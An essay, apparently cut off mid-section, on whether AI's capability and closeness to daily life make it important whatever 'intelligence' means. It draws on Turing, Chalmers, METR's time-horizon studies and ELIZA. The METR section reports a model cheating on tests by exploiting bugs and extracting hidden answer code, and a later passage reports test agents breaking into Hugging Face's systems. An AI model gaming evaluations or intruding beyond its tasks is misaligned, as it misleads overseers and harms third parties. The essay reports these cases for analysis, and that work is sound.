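# Capable software, its closeness to human life, and whether it counts as intelligent

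## What the argument claims and where the question came from

Software now drafts text, answers questions, gives advice and writes other software, and people rely on it in more parts of their lives each year. Many of them conclude from this alone that artificial intelligence (AI) deserves serious attention, whatever "intelligence" means. A separate, older dispute is about what counts as intelligent. Some hold that a system is intelligent if it does enough things well enough. Others hold that it must also work in the right way, understand what it is doing, or have purposes of its own.

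Suppose an assistant drafts a woman's letters to her landlord, advises her on whether she can take a new blood-pressure tablet with her current ones, and writes most of the code for her company's billing. Two of her colleagues review a year of its records. They agree on which letters she sent unchanged, which advice her doctor later corrected, how many faults the billing code had, and what a programmer would have charged for the same work. One colleague calls the assistant intelligent because nobody could do all that without intelligence. The other calls it a very good text machine, no more intelligent than a dictionary. A second year of records might not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on what the records show.

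Published disagreements can follow the same pattern. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* accepts much of what might support that conclusion, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and better weather prediction. But it denies that systems which appear to understand language understand it as humans do.

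### Terms

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers) that engineers train to continue text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model is one component of a larger system, such as ChatGPT. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) calls this distinction important but mostly sets it aside for convenience. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes many steps with tools to complete a task. The assistant acts as an agent when it opens the billing program, changes it, runs it and fixes what breaks.

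"Capability" here means what a system can reliably get done under stated conditions, regardless of how it does it. Researchers often estimate capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects that a benchmark is finite, so any claim about what a system can do in general extrapolates from it. She regards such a claim as unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its results. Her objection is strong against loose talk of a capability for "reasoning". It is weaker against the narrower claim that the assistant, working on this company's code with a person checking, gets nine repairs in ten right, because a good record of the work can support that claim without such a theory.

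Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most contested of the terms. People often use it for a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people define AGI, found no agreed definition. It also found that definitions that look purely technical include choices about values. For example, someone has to decide which human tasks count.

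### Two claims that come apart

Two claims need separate labels:

- Claim A: the capability of software and its intimacy (how far it enters private and daily life) are reasons to take AI seriously.
- Claim B: capability justifies calling a system "intelligent".

Rapaport accepts something close to the first while rejecting the second for present systems. He argues that language models lack many features that intelligence requires, including a concern for truth and the initiative to act without a prompt. He also argues that whether they are "really" intelligent is irrelevant to how people must learn to deal with them. In his example, he searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI summary described an actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. The summary impressed him until he checked and found that it had combined two men with the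 same name. He worries about the many readers who do not check, and that worry applies whether or not the program is intelligent.

One can also accept claim A and leave claim B open, as Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, did in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted. Mollick did not know whether two systems then new, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, were AGI, given the problems of definition. But he was confident that they outperformed people in enough areas to change how people work and live, while failing often enough in others that users still needed human expertise.

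Bender is harder to place. She rejects the term "artificial intelligence" as a marketing label for unrelated technologies, but she takes the subject very seriously, partly because of the exploitation of workers who prepare data and the use of software that purports to detect "criminality" in photographs of faces. That software does harm because people trust it to do what its makers advertise, which it cannot do. Her concern therefore does not rest on rising capability, and she would not endorse claim A as it stands. Her position does show that someone can reject the term and still be alarmed by the technologies it is used for.

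Claim B without much of claim A is rarer. The economist Tyler Cowen came near it in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He called o3 AGI, adding "seriously", but wrote in the same post that AGI is not much of a social event in itself. He expected people to take a long time to learn to use it properly, and did not expect securities prices to move significantly. Cowen was playing down the arrival of AGI as an event, but he did not go as far as saying that AI does not matter. Crows are a clearer example, since most people would call them intelligent but no government makes policy about them for that reason.

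Arguments go wrong when they confuse whether software is intelligent with how much it affects people's lives. The fact that an assistant only predicts the next word may count against calling it intelligent, but a programmer can still lose a contract to it. If millions of people depend on the assistant, that is a reason to pay attention to it, but not evidence that it understands them.

### What taking AI seriously can mean

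People can take AI seriously as a source of benefit and harm, much as they take a drug or a bridge seriously. Claim A is most secure in this sense, which depends only on AI's effects. If the assistant is wrong about the tablets, the woman may fall ill whether or not anything in the machine understood the word "tablet".

They can also take it seriously as a competitor in thought and work. This means comparing it with people, asking whether the assistant writes billing code as well as the programmer the company would otherwise hire, and at what price. A competitor does not need a mind; power looms had none and still competed with weavers. But the comparison is worth making only if the assistant is highly capable by human standards. Claim A therefore depends on a stronger premise here than it did for benefit and harm, since even a weak system can do harm.

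Taking AI seriously as a possible mind is a different matter, because a mind might understand, want or suffer, and people might owe it something. Capability and intimacy are weaker reasons for this. A description of capability leaves out how the system does its work, which is what matters on many accounts of the mind. Intimacy gives people a motive to ask whether a system has a mind, but it also inclines them to say yes too early. Rapaport recalls that some users of ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, reacted to it as though it were a real psychotherapist. ELIZA ran on simple rules. As Bender describes them, it could take the sentence "You hate me", swap the pronouns and add a stock phrase to ask why the user thought it hated them.

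A person who accepts claim A should therefore say in which of these ways they accept it, because someone can be sure that AI brings benefit and harm, fairly sure that it competes with people, and undecided on whether any system has a mind.

### Turing's question and his substitute for it

The dispute over the word usually starts from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing proposed to consider the question "Can machines think?" but dropped that wording within a paragraph. He reasoned that one would have to begin by defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed normal usage, it would be hard to avoid concluding that the answer lay in a statistical survey, such as a Gallup poll. He thought this conclusion absurd but did not explain why. One clear reason is that a poll measures what people say about machines, which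 can change while the machines stay the same. Turing replaced the question with one that he called closely related and could state in fairly unambiguous words.

The new question concerns a party game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help, but insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can say the same. The answers are typed, ideally on a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't use their voices as clues. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Some pages later he restates the problem with a man in the woman's place, and asks whether one particular digital computer, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, could play satisfactorily.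 This later version is closer to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through typed conversation.

Turing liked the game because it separates a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, so a machine doesn't need artificial skin to play. The interrogator can still raise almost any subject, and Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A machine therefore does well in the game by seeming human, which sometimes means performing worse than it could.

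Turing also saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and that such a machine could lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game satisfactorily. On his own account, then, success in the game counts for a good deal, even though failure proves little about whether a machine can think.

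Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (some 125 megabytes) play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This is a modest standard, as the interrogator may still be right seven times in ten. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected the use of words and general educated opinion to change so much by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This second forecast is about public usage and opinion, which the poll he called absurd would have measured.

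Language models have since done well in some versions of the game. It is less clear whether Turing's forecast about language came true. When Cowen called o3 AGI in April 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rudely contradicted him within a day in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). Calling software "AGI" claims much more than saying it thinks, so the episode is weak evidence against Turing. Rapaport splits the forecast into two parts. His impression is that the general public's use of words has changed, while educated opinion remains at best divided. That seems about right, though he offers no survey to support it.

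Rapaport counted only two uses of "intelligence" or "intelligent" in the paper outside its title. In one, Turing mentions the intelligence of an experimenter, who might improve a learning machine faster than evolution could. In the other, he says that intelligent behaviour "presumably" departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation. He never defines intelligence as success in the game. Rapaport goes further and reads the game as an account of how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, with no bearing on what intelligence is. The text only partly supports this reading, because Turing once calls the game "our criterion for 'thinking'", and a criterion is more than a description of people's reactions.

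"Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing's 1950 paper, already contains the different ways of taking machines seriously. Turing discusses people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be "too dreadful", and he suspects that this feeling is strongest in intellectual people, who prize thinking most. He himself hopes that machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields. He also answers the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replies that this standard, taken strictly, would leave each of us unsure that anyone else thinks, and that people normally avoid the problem by the polite convention that everyone does.

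Turing did not expect everybody to accept his substitution, and people's positions now differ largely over whether they accept it. On the definition-free argument (claim A), rising capability and intimacy are reason enough to take AI seriously however one defines intelligence, so the issue does not arise. On the capability view, a system counts as intelligent if its performance is broad and strong enough, and Chen and colleagues defend a position of this kind. On the process view, performance counts as intelligent only if the right kind of process produces it, so one would want to know how the assistant arrived at its advice about the tablets. On the purpose view, intelligence needs understanding, concerns or goals of the system's own, so one would ask whether it matters to the assistant that the woman keeps her flat.

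## The case that capability matters whatever it is called

The definition-free argument is the reasoning behind claim A. People usually put it in one sentence, which hides how much has to be true for it to work. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. Software affects people through what it does and what they do with it, whatever word they use for it.
2. Software can do more each year.
3. People give it more to do each year.
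4. When something has large and growing effects on people's lives, they should attend to it before those effects arrive in full.
5. So people should take AI seriously now, whatever "intelligence" means.

The premise about effects is nearly trivial, since bad advice about the tablets can make the woman ill whatever anyone calls the assistant. Calling it intelligent can contribute to the harm, because someone who hears the word may stop checking the advice. But the word has this effect by changing what that person believes, and the assistant's capabilities stay the same.

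The premises about growth and delegation are factual claims, and each is weak without the other. A brilliant program changes very little if nobody runs it. If every pharmacy used a poor program, it could do a great deal of damage, but that would be more a reason to worry about pharmacies' judgment than about AI's progress.

The fourth premise is a modest claim about what people ought to do. Attending to AI might mean testing it, insuring against its mistakes or rewriting liability law, and the premise is compatible with either speeding AI up or slowing it down. It includes the word "before" because laws and professional training take years to change.

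### From submarines to capacities

People often summarize the argument with a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *The threats to computing science* (1984), he described Turing's question about thinking machines as "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A naval officer wants to know how deep a submarine dives and how fast it travels, and she would learn nothing more by deciding whether to call that swimming.

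Dijkstra made the remark as an aside in a talk to a computing conference in Austin, Texas, about how pressure from society distorts research. He mentioned Turing while explaining why early computer scientists had been so unsure what their subject was. He did not claim that machines had become too capable for the word to matter. He gave examples against the idea that machines can do whatever people can do, only better and cheaper, which he called the "fundamental dogma" of the period's euphoria. He had tried in June to order a telephone for September, and learned that the order would drop out of the company's computer after thirty days. The worst manuscripts he refereed were those prepared on word processors.

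Dijkstra therefore supports the first premise and comes close to opposing the next two. His complaints still illustrate the method, because he judged computers by a telephone order and a typescript without having to decide whether they could think.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined and developed the argument for an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good had put forward in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still.

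Some philosophers object that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack understanding or a mind. Chalmers thinks this objection fails, but his argument here does not depend on refuting it. For this argument, he judges intelligence only by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. He writes that systems whose outputs seem superintelligent will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent, which applies the first premise to an extreme case.

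The stipulation still treats intelligence as a single quantity that one can compare across systems, and some researchers deny that there is any such quantity. He therefore restates the argument without it, using two capacities that he calls G and H. His restatement has three conditions:

- G amplifies itself: an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G.
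- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
- H is a capacity that people care about, and large enough increases in G produce increases in H.

If these conditions hold, G will explode, and H along with it, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes. G might be programming ability, for instance, and H a particular kind of reasoning.

Chalmers acknowledges a drawback to dropping the word "intelligence". Anyone making the argument then has to show that each capacity they care about rises with a self-amplifying one. He finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. The amplification might also fade. In one of his examples, a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, and then 2.5 per cent. If the gains keep halving, the total never rises more than about 21 per cent above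 its starting level.

Someone can accept every premise of the definition-free argument and still think an intelligence explosion is a fantasy. The argument requires only that useful or dangerous capacities increase by some route, and ordinary human engineering is enough. It can still use a technique from Chalmers's paper, which is to replace the word "intelligence" in a sentence with the capacity the speaker means and check whether the sentence is still true.

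Rapaport reaches a similar conclusion by looking at users. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between testing a machine through friendly conversation and testing it through aggressive probing. A person who accepts a search engine's AI summary as the answer to a question has treated it as equal to a knowledgeable person's reply, and so has judged a sort of Turing test in a friendly way, probably without noticing. An expert who probes hard will find features missing. Rapaport thinks the friendly judgments are a more pressing danger than AGI because people act on them every day.

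He wants people to read everything critically, including what other people write, and this remedy does not depend on the word either. He compares language models with Wikipedia, which readers distrusted at first because anyone could edit it. They came to trust it as knowledgeable people read its articles and found them generally sound, without anyone having to settle whether Wikipedia was an expert. This version of the argument rests mostly on how much people rely on the software, so it would still hold if the software stopped improving.

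### The debate between Russell and Mitchell

The word "intelligence" can cause a lot of trouble, as a 2021 debate on the Munk Debates podcast shows. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for the motion that trying to build true AI is among the most serious threats to humanity's survival. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Much of their debate was about what "intelligence" means.

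Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. Suppose someone asks a general-purpose AI to do a chore, and it burns up all the energy in the universe to do it. She argued that such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to credit it with "superhuman intelligence".

Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones. This claim is called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's ability does not determine its goals. He added that it seems very hard to write down everything people mean by "good" in a single objective fixed in advance. A machine could therefore be very effective at pursuing an objective that left out something people care about.

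A listener who later wrote about the debate concluded that Russell and Mitchell were using the word "intelligent" differently. Russell seemed to mean able to influence the future flexibly in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell seemed to mean something like responsive and helpful to the people around you. Ordinary English allows both uses. People might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursues a short-sighted goal very effectively, but happily use the word for a dog that responds well to its owner, even though the dog has little influence over events.

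The listener proposed removing the word and seeing what disagreement remained. The remaining question is whether a system that steers events flexibly, but lacks the common sense Mitchell described, could threaten human life. Her point about the word does not answer this question, because the energy in her example is gone whether or not the machine deserves to be called stupid.

Mitchell's side may have a stronger case than this diagnosis suggests. Common sense is useful for getting things done, and a machine that misread every instruction might also misread the world, so that its plans failed long before they became dangerous. That argument is about what machines can do, so it doesn't depend on whether we call them intelligent. But understanding what people want is different from acting on it, and a confidence trickster understands his victim's wishes very well. Common sense would be reassuring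 only if it included some regard for the person giving the instruction, and it is not clear why a machine would need that to be effective.

### How fast capability has grown

Much of the evidence that software can do more each year comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposes measuring a system by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

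METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each agent's time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It therefore measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

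In January, METR (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. The Decoder reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added to METR's chart in May 2026. The horizon therefore grew more than 270-fold, or about eight doublings, in roughly three years. The upper figure is uncertain, however, because only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more.

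A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a machine can do every job that takes a person two working days. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. The people whose times were used were unfamiliar with each project, like a new employee, so someone who already knew it would often have been quicker. A 50 per cent average can also combine tasks the machine always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The billing assistant might likewise get every invoice right but fail at every tax return.

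Growth does not seem to be limited to software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed a good deal between domains.

In June 2026 the method ran into a different problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different values, depending on how the researchers treated runs in which the model cheated:

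| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none stated |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test or by using methods the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The treatment of these runs matters so much because only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Counting the cheating as failure makes the curve fall early. If the researchers count it as success, the curve stays high to the end of the suite, and they have to extend it well past the longest tasks to find the crossing. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why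 that interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

If capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, the lowest value is the most defensible, because the model broke those conditions. The cheating still supports the argument that capability matters whatever it is called. The model can find a hidden answer, and anyone who relied on it would want to know that. The cheating is also a small example of what worried Russell, because the software reached its target with some ingenuity while breaking the rules that went with it.

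METR has since changed its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evidence in November 2026, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These numbers are second-hand, so they are best read as approximate.

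The models did worse at work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this with reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. The method has produced gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear.

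METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence about the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument, because it examined how much AI is speeding up that company's own research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, which is that the company's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on its own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and called that share very uncertain.

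This looks like a weak form of self-amplification, with people still directing the work. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement.

### Capability and effect

A critic can accept these figures and still say they measure the wrong thing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which distinguishes a system's capability from its power and its impact. They argue that a technology changes the economy only after people build it into products and reorganise their work around it, which tends to take decades.

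The gap is large even in software development, where programmers took up AI early and can use what it writes immediately. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of making software that people want, and the other parts had presumably not sped up as much.

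According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. However, the company's models were improving at only about twice the earlier rate. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

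The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes what the time horizons imply about capability itself, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. In OpenAI's data, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He blames a selection effect. People who build benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark, so they leave out the messier work that fills most jobs. METR partly agrees, having found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when the scoring is holistic instead of automatic.

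A defender of the argument should concede that even if the time horizon doubles in four months, nothing in the economy need double as quickly, and that it is a mistake to read METR's chart as a forecast of economic effects. But the argument doesn't depend on effects keeping pace with capability. A 30 per cent rise in releases is a substantial change in a large industry, and Naam himself calls the real-world capabilities impressive. If the effects do take decades, that is a reason to use the extra time to prepare for them.

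AI systems can also cause harm without being adopted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not assigned those agents any tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is persuasive about productivity but less reassuring about such accidents.

### Whether "capability" brings intelligence back in

Another complaint is that the argument still relies on the idea of intelligence even though it avoids the word. Its defenders talk about "general" capability and "flexible" influence over events, and a critic may reply that many people mean by intelligence a general, flexible ability to achieve goals. Chalmers faced a version of this complaint when critics said that his G was an unspecified quantity, which he had linked to an unspecified set of abilities, and that this moved the difficulty without reducing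 it.

Some claims about capability rely on a notion of intelligence more than others. "The assistant repairs nine billing faults in ten" does not rely on one. "Flexible" can also be defined without one, by counting how many different goals a user can set the system and how many obstacles a tester can put in its way before it fails. The time horizon is a mixed case. It is not defined in terms of intelligence, but it orders tasks by how long they take people, and a task that takes people a long time need not be hard for a machine in the same way.

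The complaint is much stronger against forecasts. Someone who predicts that software will soon be good at medicine or diplomacy because it is good at programming assumes that these abilities improve together. Many cognitive abilities are correlated in people, and psychologists who believe in general intelligence think it explains the correlation, but the same pattern may not hold in software. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and the new results on judgment support this view. The definition-free argument is therefore safest when its defenders list capacities one at a time, although it then supports fewer predictions.

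### Whether the word predicts how systems fail

The word "intelligent" might also be useful because it tells people what to expect. Rapaport reproduces an email from January 2024 in which a correspondent said he had asked ChatGPT for an anagram of "threads" using all seven letters. It offered "struther", which has eight letters and is not a word. When he pointed out that "threads" has no "u", the program apologised and offered "struther" again. Yet the correspondent thought that a six-page paper it wrote on the origins of the Russian revolution would be hard to tell from a person's.

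The anagram example shows why somebody might not want to call such a system intelligent, though newer systems may well handle anagrams better. If a person writes a good essay on the Russian revolution, one can safely assume they know how many letters are in "threads". Employers make similar inferences whenever they hire someone based on an interview. Calling something intelligent encourages people to assume, based on what they have seen it do, that it can do other things too, and refusing to call it that is a way to warn them that the assumption may be wrong.

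This objection is partly right. Before acting on a record of successes, people also need to know where a system fails. They can describe those failures without using the word, though, as in the warning "its essays are weak evidence about its spelling". The objection is stronger when people are deciding what to test, because nobody can test everything, and an idea about what a system fails to understand suggests where to look. Rapaport relies on such ideas himself. He urges people to be sceptical of language models partly because, in his view, they do not care about truth and are not aware of what they are saying. He therefore cannot consistently dismiss the features behind the label as irrelevant, even if he dismisses the label itself.

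### Electricity

A critic may say that if the argument works equally well for electricity, it cannot show anything particular about AI. Electricity would satisfy all the premises. Engineers found more uses for it every decade, people installed it in their homes and factories, and it killed some of those who handled it badly. None of this required anyone to think electricity was intelligent.

The best reply is to accept the comparison with electricity. Electricity deserved serious attention and got it, through wiring codes, inspectors and regulated utilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a "normal" technology, and they don't mean that it was unimportant. A defender of claim A should be content if governments and households take AI as seriously as they once took electricity.

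The comparison with electricity does rule out using this argument to support the more unusual concerns about AI, such as the fear that people will lose control of it. Those concerns need their own premises, and some evidence bears on them. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did something like opening an electricity meter and changing the reading, which an electric motor does not do. Anthropic's models now seem to help design their successors, which dynamos did not do. Anyone can describe both differences without the word "intelligent", but neither follows from the fact that software does more each year.

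## How close software has come to human life, and why that adds to the case

The definition-free argument relies partly on the premise that people give software more to do each year. That premise covers very different kinds of involvement. A company can hand its invoices to an assistant that nobody confides in, while a teenager may tell a chatbot things she tells nobody else and never use it for anything practical. Intimacy is easier to measure when divided into three strands:

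- Reach is how many people use the software, and how often.
- Dependence is what would stop working, or work worse, without it.
- Personal closeness is what people confide to the software, what they feel about it and what they let it decide.

Reach, dependence and closeness don't always occur together. Card-payment software has wide reach and shops depend on it, but nobody tells it their troubles. A companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, may have only a few thousand users who each tell it a great deal. An assistant can combine dependence with closeness if, for example, a woman's company needs it for billing and she also uses it to draft letters to her landlord and ask about her medication, which reveals something about her health.

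### Why closeness multiplies effects

A rough estimate of a piece of software's total effect is the number of users, times how often each one uses it, times the average effect of each use. The first two numbers measure its reach. Dependence and personal closeness can raise the third, because people check a trusted adviser less carefully, and people with no alternative have to accept whatever the software does.

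*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day to the consumer versions of ChatGPT in June 2025. If one message in a million led to a serious mistake, such as taking two drugs that react badly together, there would be about 2,600 serious mistakes a day. That error rate is invented for illustration. A far more capable system with a thousand users, each sending 20 messages a day, would have to cause a serious mistake with about one message in eight to do as much damage. The same arithmetic applies to benefits.

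The effect of a single use also varies widely. If a man asks a program at three in the morning whether his chest pain can wait, a one-sentence answer may matter more than a year of well-edited emails. The program needs very little capability to influence him, provided he trusts it.

Another problem with scale is that the mistakes are not independent. A thousand pharmacists make different errors on different days, and they sometimes catch each other's. When a company updates a model that hundreds of millions of people use, the advice can change for all of them at once.

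The multiplication overstates the effect of software that replaces something similar. Without the software, the man with chest pain might have searched the web and found worse advice, or called a doctor. The software's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and usage figures alone don't measure that difference.

### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to study conversation between people and computers in ordinary language. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects back what the patient says. This role concealed how little knowledge the program contained, because a therapist can turn a remark about a patient's boyfriend into a question without knowing anything about the subject.

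Weizenbaum reported that even his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later called that story arrogant. She thought the secretary had needed somewhere to put her feelings, and that he had mistaken the need for stupidity. The secretary may have wrongly believed that ELIZA understood her, or she may only have wanted to put something into words in private, in which case she may have had no false belief about the program. Her request to be left alone fits both explanations, so how people behave towards a chatbot is an uncertain guide even to what they think it is.

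The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might mistake for gratitude. The effect can persist in people who know how the program works. Users may even help produce it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle found that many of them avoided questions that would have confused ELIZA.

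### Weiser's disappearing computers and Otto's notebook

ELIZA's users noticed the computer and treated it somewhat like a person. Mark Weiser, who led computer science research at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, expected computers to enter daily life by going unnoticed. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he wrote that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. His model was writing, which appears on street signs and sweet wrappers and which people take in without deciding to read. He imagined rooms with more than a hundred small computers, and pointed out that a computer could adapt usefully to its room without artificial intelligence.

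Weiser's account describes dependence on technology better than personal closeness to it. People tend to notice the kind of technology he describes when it breaks. Much of today's AI, such as spam filters, works the same way, so someone who has never opened a chatbot may still rely on AI.

The philosopher Andy Clark, writing with Chalmers, went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a tool can become part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes useful information. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too.

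Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because it was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked in his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. In both cases, a stored address and a wish to see the exhibition explain the walk. The main difference is that Inga's address is stored inside her skull, and they see no reason why that should matter.

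Clark and Chalmers did not extend this to every object a person uses. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they were less sure that this fourth condition was necessary. The woman's assistant could meet the first two conditions. It meets the third only if she accepts its answers without question, which would be unwise because her doctor has had to correct some of them. It fails the fourth whenever it gives her new advice, because she had no view on whether the tablets were safe together until it produced one. A file of her own notes is therefore a better candidate for part of her mind than a chatbot that writes new answers.

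Some philosophers, including Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that constantly using a tool does not make it part of anyone's thinking. Who is right hardly matters for the definition-free argument, because if someone steals the notebook, Otto loses information he relies on whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. Even on Clark and Chalmers's view, the mind is Otto's, so their argument gives no reason to call the notebook intelligent.

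### What people use chatbots for

ChatGPT launched in November 2022. By July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, or 700 million people, were sending it 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each, according to Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

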